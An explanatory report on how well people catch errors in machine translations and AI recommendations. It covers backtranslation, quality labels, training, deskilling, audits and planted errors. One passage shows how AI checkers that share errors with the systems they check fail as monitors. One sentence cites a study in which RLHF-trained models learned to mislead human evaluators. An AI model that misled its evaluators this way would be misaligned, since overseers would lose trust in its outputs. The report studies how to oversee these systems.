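The explanation raised the hit rate about as much as the question-and-answer table did, but partly by making people more suspicious of translations in general. On good translations, it led people to change 31 approvals into needless flags and 24 needless flags into approvals. People still rated it as helpful as the table (both averaged 4.39 out of 5), so asking staff which aid they like is a poor way to choose one. The explanations came from Llama 3, a 2024 model, and newer models would probably write better ones.

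The office's clerk, if they did as well with the question-and-answer table, would catch about 14 of the 20 bad letters each week and flag 149 sound ones. At £20 a letter, second opinions would cost £3,260 a week. With the explanation, the clerk would catch about as many bad letters, but second opinions would cost nearly £6,000.

Results in the office would probably be worse, because errors are much rarer in its letters than in the study. The participants also judged single sentences, and a clerk who flagged 15.2% of sound sentences would flag at least one in about four out of five sound ten-sentence letters. It may therefore be better to use the aid only for the sentences that matter most, such as the one that gives the deadline for an appeal.

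### How backtranslation fails

Backtranslation involves two translations, and the clerk can read only the second. An error in the second translation can therefore make a correct first translation look wrong, or hide a mistake in the first.

| | Return trip is accurate | Return trip is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish is right | The English texts match, and the clerk approves | The English texts differ, and the clerk flags a sound letter |
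| Spanish is wrong | The English texts differ, and the clerk can catch the error | The error may disappear, and the clerk approves a bad letter |

Back-translation can hide an error when the system translating the text back produces what such a sentence usually means instead of what this one means. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) planted 5,332 errors in translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages and had a small language model translate the passages back into English. By an automatic check, 81% of the errors were visible in the English. That fell to 65% after Oksanen trained the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer.

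Training made planted errors harder to see, most of all when the error had weakened an obligation, for example by changing "must" to "should". The share of these errors visible in the English fell from 94% to 30%. In one example, the Estonian text had been changed to say that used oil "should" be collected, and the trained model translated this as "must". Standard measures of translation quality improved at the same time, because the model's output had become more like the original English. An office that has customised a translator on its own past letters should probably use a different system to translate text back into the original language.

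Back-translation can also make a correct translation look wrong. When the untrained model translated the manuals' unaltered text, the automatic check found apparent discrepancies in 24% of passages. Some of these translations may really have differed from the English, but a clerk who sees many false discrepancies may start to blame every discrepancy on the back-translation.

Backtranslation helps reviewers notice omissions. Oksanen read 19 backtranslations of passages that had lost a condition such as "after cleaning", and could see in all 19 that the condition was missing. The question-and-answer table should help in the same way if one of its questions covers the missing fact. But the table also relies on a backtranslation, and if that backtranslation corrects an error, the two answers will match despite the error.

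### Quality scores and dangerous errors

Quality estimation uses a model to predict how good a translation is without comparing it with a correct one. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared this method with backtranslation. In their study, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with either a backtranslation or one of three quality labels.

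The physicians' decisions were scored in a way that penalised confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Quality labels raised their average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while backtranslation left it almost unchanged (7.9 before and 8.6 after). However, physicians with backtranslations were much better at catching dangerous errors. For example, 94% of them withheld a mistranslated instruction about antibiotic doses, compared with 53% of those with quality labels. For a sentence about draining a patient's knee, 91% of those with backtranslations made the right decision, compared with 37% of those with quality labels.

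The software had given both of these translations its middle label, used for text that keeps most of the original meaning. It gave its worst label to a life-threatening mistranslation about epilepsy drugs, and 80% of the physicians who saw the labels made the right decision about it. In total, bilingual physicians judged that nine translations posed at least a moderate risk, but the software gave only two of them its worst label. It predicts general quality, and a single wrong word can lower that only slightly and still harm a patient.

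The physicians with backtranslations probably also withheld more good translations, which would explain why their overall score hardly improved. An office mainly worried about serious errors may accept this. But the researchers deliberately chose error-prone sentences, and 13 of the 28 translations were inadequate. With far fewer bad translations, needless flags would make up a larger share of all flags.

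Backtranslation can also make people more confident without improving the translation. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues asked 52 English speakers to write messages for online forms. Software translated the messages into Czech or Estonian, and the participants could reword their English until they were satisfied. Depending on the task, they saw a backtranslation, highlights on words the software had probably mistranslated, suggested paraphrases, a combination of these, or no aid.

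Over 2,486 completed tasks, participants' confidence averaged 4.15 out of 5 with backtranslation alone and 3.61 with no aid. Native speakers rated the resulting translations 4.24 with backtranslation and 4.17 with no aid, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlights alone did not improve the translations either. Confidence correlated only weakly with translation quality (0.14).

Rewording the English sometimes helped. "I teach my son English" became a Czech sentence about an Englishman, and adding the word "language" fixed the translation. But when people reworded a message using a backtranslation, the translation matched their English better while their English drifted away from the message they were supposed to send. An office that rewords a letter for the translator would need to check that the letter keeps its original meaning.

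These results are compatible with those of Ki and colleagues, because Zouhar and colleagues measured the quality of the final translation, not people's ability to spot bad ones. The translations were also already good, which left little room for improvement. Still, reading a backtranslation may make a clerk more confident in a letter without making the letter better.

### Warning colours for doctors

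Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests, plus a numerical rating and coloured light for each recommendation.

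Three AI models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the light's colour. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it reached 100%.

Physicians who saw the reminder and signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the size of the loss in the team's first trial, where flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points, although the comparison is rough because the trials differed in other ways. The physicians received the reminder and signals together, so the trial cannot show which helped.

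All three models may miss the same mistake. A doctor who might have doubted the recommendation would then see a reassuring colour next to it, much as the physicians in Mehandru and colleagues' study saw a reassuring label on a wrong antibiotic dose. The trial may understate this risk because the researchers planted the errors. One of the three models, GPT-5.1, also powered the ChatGPT recommendations. In ordinary use, it would have to detect its own mistakes, which is probably harder than detecting planted ones.

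### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions. People had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. They looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

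| How people worked | Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Found the right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI suggestion with an explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI suggestion with cognitive forcing | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing prevented some of the harm from wrong suggestions, but people still did much worse on those questions than they would have alone. Overall scores were almost equal, which implies that people with cognitive forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right. The three versions of cognitive forcing did not differ significantly.

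The researchers also tested showing the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low. This worked no better than an explanation alone. People can see from a low confidence figure that something may be wrong, but they still need a way to identify the error.

Deciding first can help a doctor or caseworker who is able to form an opinion without the AI. It helps the clerk much less, because the clerk has little basis for judging the Spanish. Ki and colleagues' participants all made a decision before they saw an aid, and those first decisions caught only about half of the bad translations. However, the clerk could list the facts the recipient needs, then open the backtranslation and look for each one. That might stop the clerk from skimming a fluent text, though it would not reveal an error that the backtranslation had corrected.

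### Links to source passages

For a summary, the simplest aid is a link from each statement to the passage that supports it. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so making checks easier should help. For example, if links cut the time to check a statement from three minutes to 30 seconds, a caseworker could check a 40-statement summary in 20 minutes instead of two hours.

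But links don't help reviewers notice omissions, and they may reassure people who never click them. The same review finds that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An organisation that adds links should therefore record whether reviewers open them, and check that the linked passages support the statements.

### A second AI as checker

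An organisation could also have another AI compare the source and the output, but a model that detects planted errors well may not give useful alerts on real text. Oksanen trained a small model that detected 91% of planted errors and flagged only 3.4% of unaltered passages. But of the 20 alerts Oksanen examined on real Finnish translations, 19 were false, because the model had learned to treat normal Finnish ways of expressing obligations and negations as signs of error.

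A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two systems are both wrong:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Suppose the office's translator gets 2% of letters wrong and a checker misjudges 5%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of letters, or one in 1,000. The table shows how quickly that share grows as the correlation rises.

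| Correlation between errors | Bad letters caught out of 20 | Bad letters missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.26 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.36 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.62 (the maximum possible here) | 0 | 20 |

The two middle values in the table come from an experiment in which Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same claims, using a simple readout of the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table is not a forecast for translation, but the researchers note that errors may be even more correlated when one model checks another's output.

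Choosing a checker from another company may not help much. In the same experiment, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, compared with 8.9% when they came from different families. The benefit was small partly because the models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation. Errors are rarer in the office example, so a lower correlation would help more there.

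Other studies find that AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Models used as judges marked mistakes they shared as correct, so they overrated less accurate models.

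Checking an output with a different kind of AI doesn't necessarily catch the errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a system designed to choose between fixed answers, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that system's confident errors. Adding more AI checkers also has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading AI judges provides only about as much independent information as two.

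A much simpler program may make errors that are more independent. Oksanen tested a rule that only compared the numbers and units in the two texts. It caught every planted number and unit error, including some that the trained model missed, and flagged only 0.8% of unaltered passages. It raised false alarms over harmless changes in format, such as a different thousands separator. A similar rule could catch a wrong payment or deadline in the office's letters, but it could not catch a missing "not".

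## Does training or experience make reviewers better at catching errors?

An organisation that wants its reviewers to catch more errors can warn them that the tool makes mistakes, send them on a general course about AI, let them practise on cases where the tool fails, or teach them the skill the tool replaces, such as Spanish or medical diagnosis. The term "staff training" could accurately describe any of these, from a one-minute warning to years of language study.

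Warnings and practice with failures mainly affect how much a reviewer checks, while learning the underlying skill affects whether the reviewer can recognise an error when looking at it. The main problem for the clerk who reads no Spanish is being unable to recognise errors.

### Telling people that the tool makes mistakes

Skitka (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, asked whether two people would be less prone to automation bias than one. An experiment in Skitka's report for NASA tested this and also compared three kinds of briefing. In it, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the simulated flight task from the report's first experiment, which had 80 students. The task again included six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

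| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the gauges | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid against the gauges | 3.31 |
| You must check, because people tend to over-rely on aids and make two kinds of error | 2.59 |

Explaining the problem to students cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, though they still followed more than two in five. Ordering them to check the instructions made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. Students working in pairs did no better than those working alone.

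None of the briefings helped students catch the events that the aid failed to announce. They missed an average of 1.85 of the six. A likely reason is that a missing alert, unlike a wrong instruction, doesn't show a person when and where to look.

In the first experiment, students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. In a third experiment, 70 students imagined being a pilot whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. When they knew how reliable each source was, they generally followed the more reliable one and showed no overall preference for the computer. People seem able to weigh conflicting evidence once it is in front of them, but in the simulation they often failed to look for it.

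A notice saying that machine translations may contain errors is therefore unlikely to help the clerk much. The clerk probably knows this already, and has no gauge that shows whether a translation is correct. Telling the clerk to compare every date and amount in the original and the translation would be more useful, because the clerk can do that.

### What a 20-hour course can prove

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that all the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial had taken a 20-hour AI course, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Flawed AI advice still lowered their scores by 14 points.

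This shows that people can take such a course and still be misled. The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, it had no untrained physicians for comparison. The result fits three very different effects of the course, depending on how much untrained physicians would have lost. The figures in the left column are invented.

| Points untrained physicians would lose to flawed advice | Effect of the course |
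|---|---|
| 25 | It prevented 11 points of harm |
| 14 | It made no difference to the harm |
| 5 | It added 9 points of harm, perhaps by making physicians overconfident |

The course could be worthwhile even if the loss from flawed advice were unchanged. If training raised scores by five points with both sound and flawed advice, the gap would stay at 14 points, but the trained physicians would do better in both cases.

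To find out whether the training helps reviewers catch errors, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give half of each group flawed advice. Comparing physicians who chose to take a course with those who didn't would be less convincing, since people who volunteer for 20 hours of training may already be more careful.

An organisation that cites such a course as a safeguard has the same gap in its evidence, because it can show that its staff attended but not how many errors they would have missed without it. A general course can explain why language models make mistakes, but it cannot teach a clerk the Spanish needed to catch them.

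### Letting people see the tool fail

Seeing a tool fail affects people more than hearing that it might. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking to display tank levels, flow rates and other readings.

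All the students heard that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they noticed. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then missed one, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

| | Warned only | Warned and saw missed alarms in training |
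|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

Students who had practiced with missed alarms responded much better to the first missed alarm than students who had only been warned. By the second, the warned students had caught up, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. But the practice did not protect students from a wrong diagnosis, which was a new kind of failure.

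An earlier experiment by the same research group had found the reverse. According to Bahner and colleagues, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no more checking while the aid showed no fault. In both experiments, students learned to distrust only the function that had failed. This is reasonable, since a tool can be good at one thing and bad at another, but it means that training has to include every kind of failure that matters. Bahner and colleagues recommend this, although trainers can only include failures they have thought of.

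In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation to study whether what people learn from seeing an aid fail lasts as the aid keeps working correctly. Half of their 88 students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Every student received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it: no earlier failure | Followed it: earlier failure |
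|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut the share of students who followed the later wrong diagnosis from 20% to 5%. Nearly all of that difference came from students who had seen only five correct diagnoses in between. With 20 in between, the difference was very small, although the groups are too small to show that the benefit faded. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure kept checking more of the relevant readings than those who had not (97% against 92%) for the full two hours.

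Checking the readings was not always enough to catch the error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. An office that counts how often its clerk opens a backtranslation could be misled in the same way, because the clerk may open it without reading it.

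These percentages do not apply to other jobs, or even to other simulations. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, note that 21% of people followed a wrong diagnosis in one of the group's earlier experiments and 75% in another. They also found that the aid's failures affected people's trust and checking more strongly than its successes did. In the simulations, practice with failures reduced some errors but left others. This is consistent with the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training does not prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate".

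The students also had a large advantage over the clerk: they had spent hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, so they knew how to check once they decided to. If a manager showed the clerk a Spanish letter that wrongly said "you may not appeal", the clerk would be alarmed but no better at spotting the next such error.

Practice with failures could still help the clerk use an aid properly. The office could prepare letters with planted errors that show up in the backtranslation, such as a missing deadline, a reversed permission or a wrong payment. It should mix in correctly translated letters so that the clerk does not learn to flag everything. It should also include some letters whose Spanish is wrong but whose backtranslation looks fine. Otherwise, the clerk may come to trust the backtranslation as much as the students trusted the parts of the aid they had never seen fail.

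### Practice needs cues that the learner can perceive

The simulations tested people who could check the tool. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people who know the source language well, a little or hardly at all get better at predicting a translator's errors.

The study recruited 45 people online, most of them proficient in English. Each worked through 16 short passages, listening to French sentences and reading a machine's English translation of each one. Participants could replace any of the machine-translated sentences with a professional translation before a separate AI system answered a multiple-choice question using only the English.

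A right answer from the system earned the participant up to 12 points, minus a deduction for each sentence the participant replaced. In a four-sentence passage, replacing one sentence left nine points, replacing two left six and replacing all four left none. If the system answered wrongly because the participant had left a bad sentence in place, the participant lost six points. Eleven of the 16 passages contained a bad sentence. To score well, participants therefore had to find the bad sentence rather than replace every sentence.

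| Knowledge of French | People | Average change in points with each question | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 | −0.002 | 38.5 |
| Intermediate | 18 | +0.196 | 40.5 |
| Fluent | 14 | +0.163 | 57.0 |

By the last passage, people with intermediate French were earning about three points more per question than at the start, and fluent people about two and a half more. People with basic French earned no more than at the start. The system answered slightly more of their questions correctly over time, but Han and colleagues found that this group tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty, which cancelled the gain. In signal detection terms, they seem to have become more willing to flag sentences but no better at telling good ones from bad.

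Participants learned most easily from unnatural or incomplete English and from signs that the system had misheard a word. The topic of a passage was the hardest cue for them to use, even though the system translated sport worse than science. When asked afterwards what they had learned to look for, they most often mentioned unnatural, word-for-word translation.

Someone with basic French can see that an English sentence is odd, but often cannot tell whether the speaker said something odd or the system made a mistake. This may be why practice helped that group so little. A score teaches reviewers only if they can connect it with something they noticed, so feedback won't help when right and wrong sentences look the same to them.

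The effect of showing people a French transcript fits this explanation. Among people with intermediate French, those who saw a transcript had an average final score of 56.7, compared with 30.0 for those without any aid. Among people with basic French, the averages were 34.0 with a transcript and 39.6 without any aid. Each of these groups had only four to six people, so the figures are rough, but a French transcript is of little use to someone who cannot read it.

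Han and colleagues' grouping method may exaggerate the importance of knowing French. They first grouped participants by self-described French ability, then moved some up or down according to how closely their ratings of translations matched an automatic quality score. Participants who judged translations badly were therefore more likely to end up in the basic group, regardless of their French. Participants gave those ratings during the session, so quick learners also had a better chance of moving up.

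At work, the clerk gets no score, so ten years in the job can make a clerk very confident without any of the feedback that Han and colleagues' participants got in 40 minutes.

The office could give the clerk some feedback by paying a translator to mark a sample of letters and explain each error. The clerk could then learn which kinds of English sentence tend to produce errors, such as those with unusual names, but would not learn to see the errors in the Spanish. Even in Han and colleagues' experiment, people with basic French lost the fewest points on errors involving names and rare words.

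### How much of the language is enough?

Teaching the clerk Spanish would address the real problem, but a little Spanish might not be enough. The museum visitors who knew some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning, whereas Han and colleagues' intermediate group improved with practice. The results may differ because the museum visitors had only four attempts, or because Han and colleagues moved people who rated translations badly out of the intermediate group.

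Reviewers with more expertise tend to catch more errors. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment did better than the others, but even they followed many wrong suggestions. Professional translators also missed many planted errors. No researcher randomly assigned people to spend years learning radiology or a language, so some of the difference may come from who stays in a profession. Either way, an office with Spanish letters to send this week can get them checked sooner by paying someone who already knows Spanish than by training its staff.

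### Losing the skill

Working with AI may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen helps doctors find adenomas while it is on. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

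Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI routinely. They counted only colonoscopies performed without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

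HMP Global Learning Network reports that the decline remained in an analysis that also included patients' age and sex. But nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the season or the kind of patient who had a colonoscopy without AI. Sánchez adds that the study does not show whether the decline lasts or what caused it. The doctors may have lost some ability to recognise adenomas, or they may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's help. Retraining would address a loss of ability but not necessarily less careful searching.

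Other colonoscopy studies suggest the opposite. In one, doctors' detection rates did not fall and the researchers saw no sign of deskilling, though they agreed that their result called for caution. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had learned with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so a difference in talent could explain the result. Another possibility is that AI helps beginners by showing them what to look for, while experienced doctors, who already know this, have more skill to lose.

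If the decline is real, it matters for review because the doctor is supposed to catch the adenomas that the AI fails to mark. One expert who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre warned that human oversight could suffer if experts put less effort into their own decisions after AI is introduced. Budzyń and colleagues did not directly measure how well doctors catch what the AI misses, because they studied colonoscopies with the AI off.

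A bilingual caseworker who used to write the office's Spanish letters and now only approves machine-written ones could lose skill in the same way. She would still have the best qualifications of any reviewer in the office, and no statistic in its files would show her decline. Her replacement might never have written a letter in Spanish, and so would start with less skill.

The office could ask her to translate a few letters a month before she sees the machine's version, and have another translator assess her translations. This would keep her in practice, and worsening assessments would reveal a decline. Sánchez similarly proposes auditing how well professionals perform without AI, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

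## How can an error rate be estimated without an answer key?

The office does not know how many of its letters contain a serious error, or how many of those its reviewer catches. It knows how many letters the reviewer approves, and it could easily count edits and complaints or ask staff whether they like the tool, but none of these figures measures accuracy.

### Figures that don't measure accuracy

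An approval rate depends on the reviewer as well as the letters, and it can rise with hardly any gain in accuracy, as it did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. An edit rate counts changes of style along with corrections.

Satisfaction is no better a guide, because people can be just as pleased with an error they don't recognise. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) asked students to rate the correctness of an AI's feedback on their physics solutions on a five-point scale. Correct feedback averaged 4.3, and incorrect feedback averaged 4.0, which is still high. Only nine of the 36 ratings were of incorrect feedback, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

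Complaints come from the people who receive the letters, but many aggrieved patients never complain, according to *Learning from complaints in healthcare*, because they expect little to come of it or don't know their rights or where to go. People from ethnic minorities and people with less income or education complain less than their numbers would suggest. *If They Help Us, We Can Help Them* quotes a report on hospitals in Australia's Northern Territory that found Indigenous people "grossly underrepresented in complaints figures". The paper recommends letting patients complain in their first language. Staff reports may have the same gap. In *Beyond the report*, a study of maternity services, an anaesthetist suspected that staff under-report incidents involving patients who don't speak English.

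The office's Spanish letters go to people who face several of these barriers. If complaints fell, the translations might have improved, or fewer recipients might know how to complain.

Drug companies have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies not to use those reports to state how common a side effect is, and recommends a calculation based on the number of patients studied instead. The same calculation works for letters.

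### Checking a random sample

In a blind audit, a qualified person checks a random sample of outputs without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Suppose a translator checks 300 random letters that the office's reviewer approved and finds no serious errors. Other approved letters could still have serious errors, since a sample can miss rare ones. If a share p of the approved letters has serious errors, the chance of finding none in 300 random letters is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the office can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of approved letters have serious errors.

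If n checks find no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The table shows how slowly the bound falls as spending on checks rises, if a translator charges £20 a letter.

| Letters checked, all sound | 95% upper bound on error rate | Bad letters a week at that rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 28 of 942 | £2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 9 of 942 | £6,000 |
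| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 of 942 | £20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 of 942 | £60,000 |

Halving the upper bound on the error rate doubles the number of letters the office has to check. Finding an error raises the bound, so with one error in the sample, the office would need about 470 letters instead of 300 to support the same claim that the error rate is at most 1%.

In fact, the office would be unlikely to get a clean sample, because 12 of its 942 approved letters are wrong each week. If it checked 30 letters a week for ten weeks, at £600 a week, it would expect to find about four errors. Four errors in 300 letters would give an estimated error rate of 1.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5% to 3.4%, or between 5 and 32 wrong letters a week. Since the reviewer catches eight a week, the hit rate could be between 20% and 62%. The checks would cost £6,000 and leave a wide range, but the office previously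 had no estimate.

*Missing data as data* points out that a sample provides somewhat stronger evidence when it covers much of the whole group. If all 300 sound letters came from the same week, the office could conclude that at most seven of that week's 942 letters were bad, instead of nine, but it would learn nothing about other weeks.

The result also depends on how well the auditor detects errors. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. The professional translators in Sarti and van Tellingen's experiments missed between 37.5% and 56% of planted errors when they worked without aids. If an auditor catches 60% of errors, checking 300 letters is equivalent to checking 180 perfectly, so finding no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at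 about 1.7% instead of 1%.

The auditor should compare the letter with the English original, not just with another translation. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) notes that a second translation shows only one acceptable way to express the source, so a letter that differs from it is not necessarily wrong.

The auditor also needs a clear question. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) asked bilingual annotators whether a translation preserved the important meaning of the source. They could answer yes, no (if an error could mislead a reader) or unsure, and after a "no" they marked the shortest passage containing the error. The office could use the same question and answers, but should send "unsure" letters to a second translator rather than count them as sound. It should also mix in some letters that the reviewer flagged, because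 an auditor who knows that every letter has passed review may expect to find no errors.

Checking only the letters that software rates as risky can't provide an error rate for all the letters, because the checked ones are not typical, though it may find more errors per pound. The software itself also needs checking. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested ways to pick out doubtful translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Its risk signals required no human translation of a new passage, but the researchers still used human translations to test how well the signals worked.

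### Planting errors

An organisation can measure a reviewer's hit rate more directly by planting known errors, called seeded errors, among real outputs. Suppose it plants 50 errors over several weeks and the reviewer catches 20. The estimated hit rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. If the reviewer also catches eight real errors a week, and these are 40% of the total, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 real errors a week. At the ends of the interval, the total would be about 15 or 29. The actual range is wider because the number of real errors caught also varies by chance.

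Airports have used a similar method for years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It measures how many threats screeners detect and gives them feedback they would otherwise rarely get. It also makes threats less rare, which should counter people's tendency to miss rare targets. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

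Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images with projected threats from a European airport. Staff there detected 88% of projected threats. The screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic, for example because the threat seemed to pass through another object or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

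The researchers conclude that screeners' hit rate for projected threats probably overstates the share of real threats they would catch. The rate can still be useful for comparing screeners, because those who detect more projected threats also do better on a certification test.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used the results to improve the images. It could replace images that nearly everyone spotted and reconsider those that screeners often missed, according to a 2016 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. But nearly 14% of airports reported no results in 2013. The TSA said software problems with new X-ray machines had kept the system off for long periods at some airports. The agency also had no process for checking whether every airport had sent its data.

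The TSA also had people try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, which tests more of the process than an image on a screen does. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general ran its own covert tests and found deficiencies in screeners' performance, according to a later GAO report.

Unrealistic errors would cause the same problem in the office. Suppose it planted 25 wrong dates or amounts and 25 altered meanings, and a clerk who compared the digits caught 18 of the wrong numbers and two of the altered meanings. The overall hit rate would be 40%, so catching eight real errors would imply about 20 in all. But if four out of five real errors were altered meanings, the hit rate for real errors would be only about 21%, and catching eight would imply about 38. To avoid this, the office could plant copies of errors its auditor has found, in about the same proportions.

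Seeding also makes bad letters more common, and a reviewer who knows about the planted errors may check more carefully. The hit rate measured during seeding could therefore fall if the office stopped planting errors.

A planted error must never reach a recipient. In airport screening, a projected gun exists only on the screener's monitor, but a software fault could send out a letter containing a planted error. The safest design is to show the altered letter only on the review screen and hold back the original. Once the reviewer has decided, the software can reveal the planted error and add the original to the review queue, since nobody has reviewed it yet.

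### Comparing two reviewers

Two people who independently review the same letters can provide an estimate without any planted errors. Suppose the office's reviewer finds eight serious errors, a second reviewer finds ten, and four are on both lists. The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's eight errors, which suggests a hit rate of 50%. If ten errors are half of the total, there must be 20:

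8 × 10 / 4 = 20

Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The two reviewers found 14 different errors between them, and the estimated total is 20, so about six escaped both. With such small numbers, one error can change the estimate a lot. If three errors were on both lists instead of four, the estimated total would be about 27, and if five were, it would be 16.

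The estimate must count only errors that a translator has confirmed. The office's reviewer flags 58 letters a week, but only eight of them contain a serious error, so an estimate based on the raw flags would include 50 letters without one.

The calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find, but usually some errors are hard for everyone. If the letters contained another 20 errors that neither reviewer could notice, the lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 20 even though the true total would be 40.

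Even a moderate correlation between two reviewers' misses makes the estimate too low. The formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for shared mistakes between AI models can be used to calculate the shortfall. Suppose there are 20 errors, the reviewers catch 40% and 50% of them, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, the average they found for models from the same family. Both reviewers would then catch nearly six of the same errors, instead of the four expected if their misses were independent, and the estimate would be about 14. Nobody has measured this correlation for people reviewing the office's letters.

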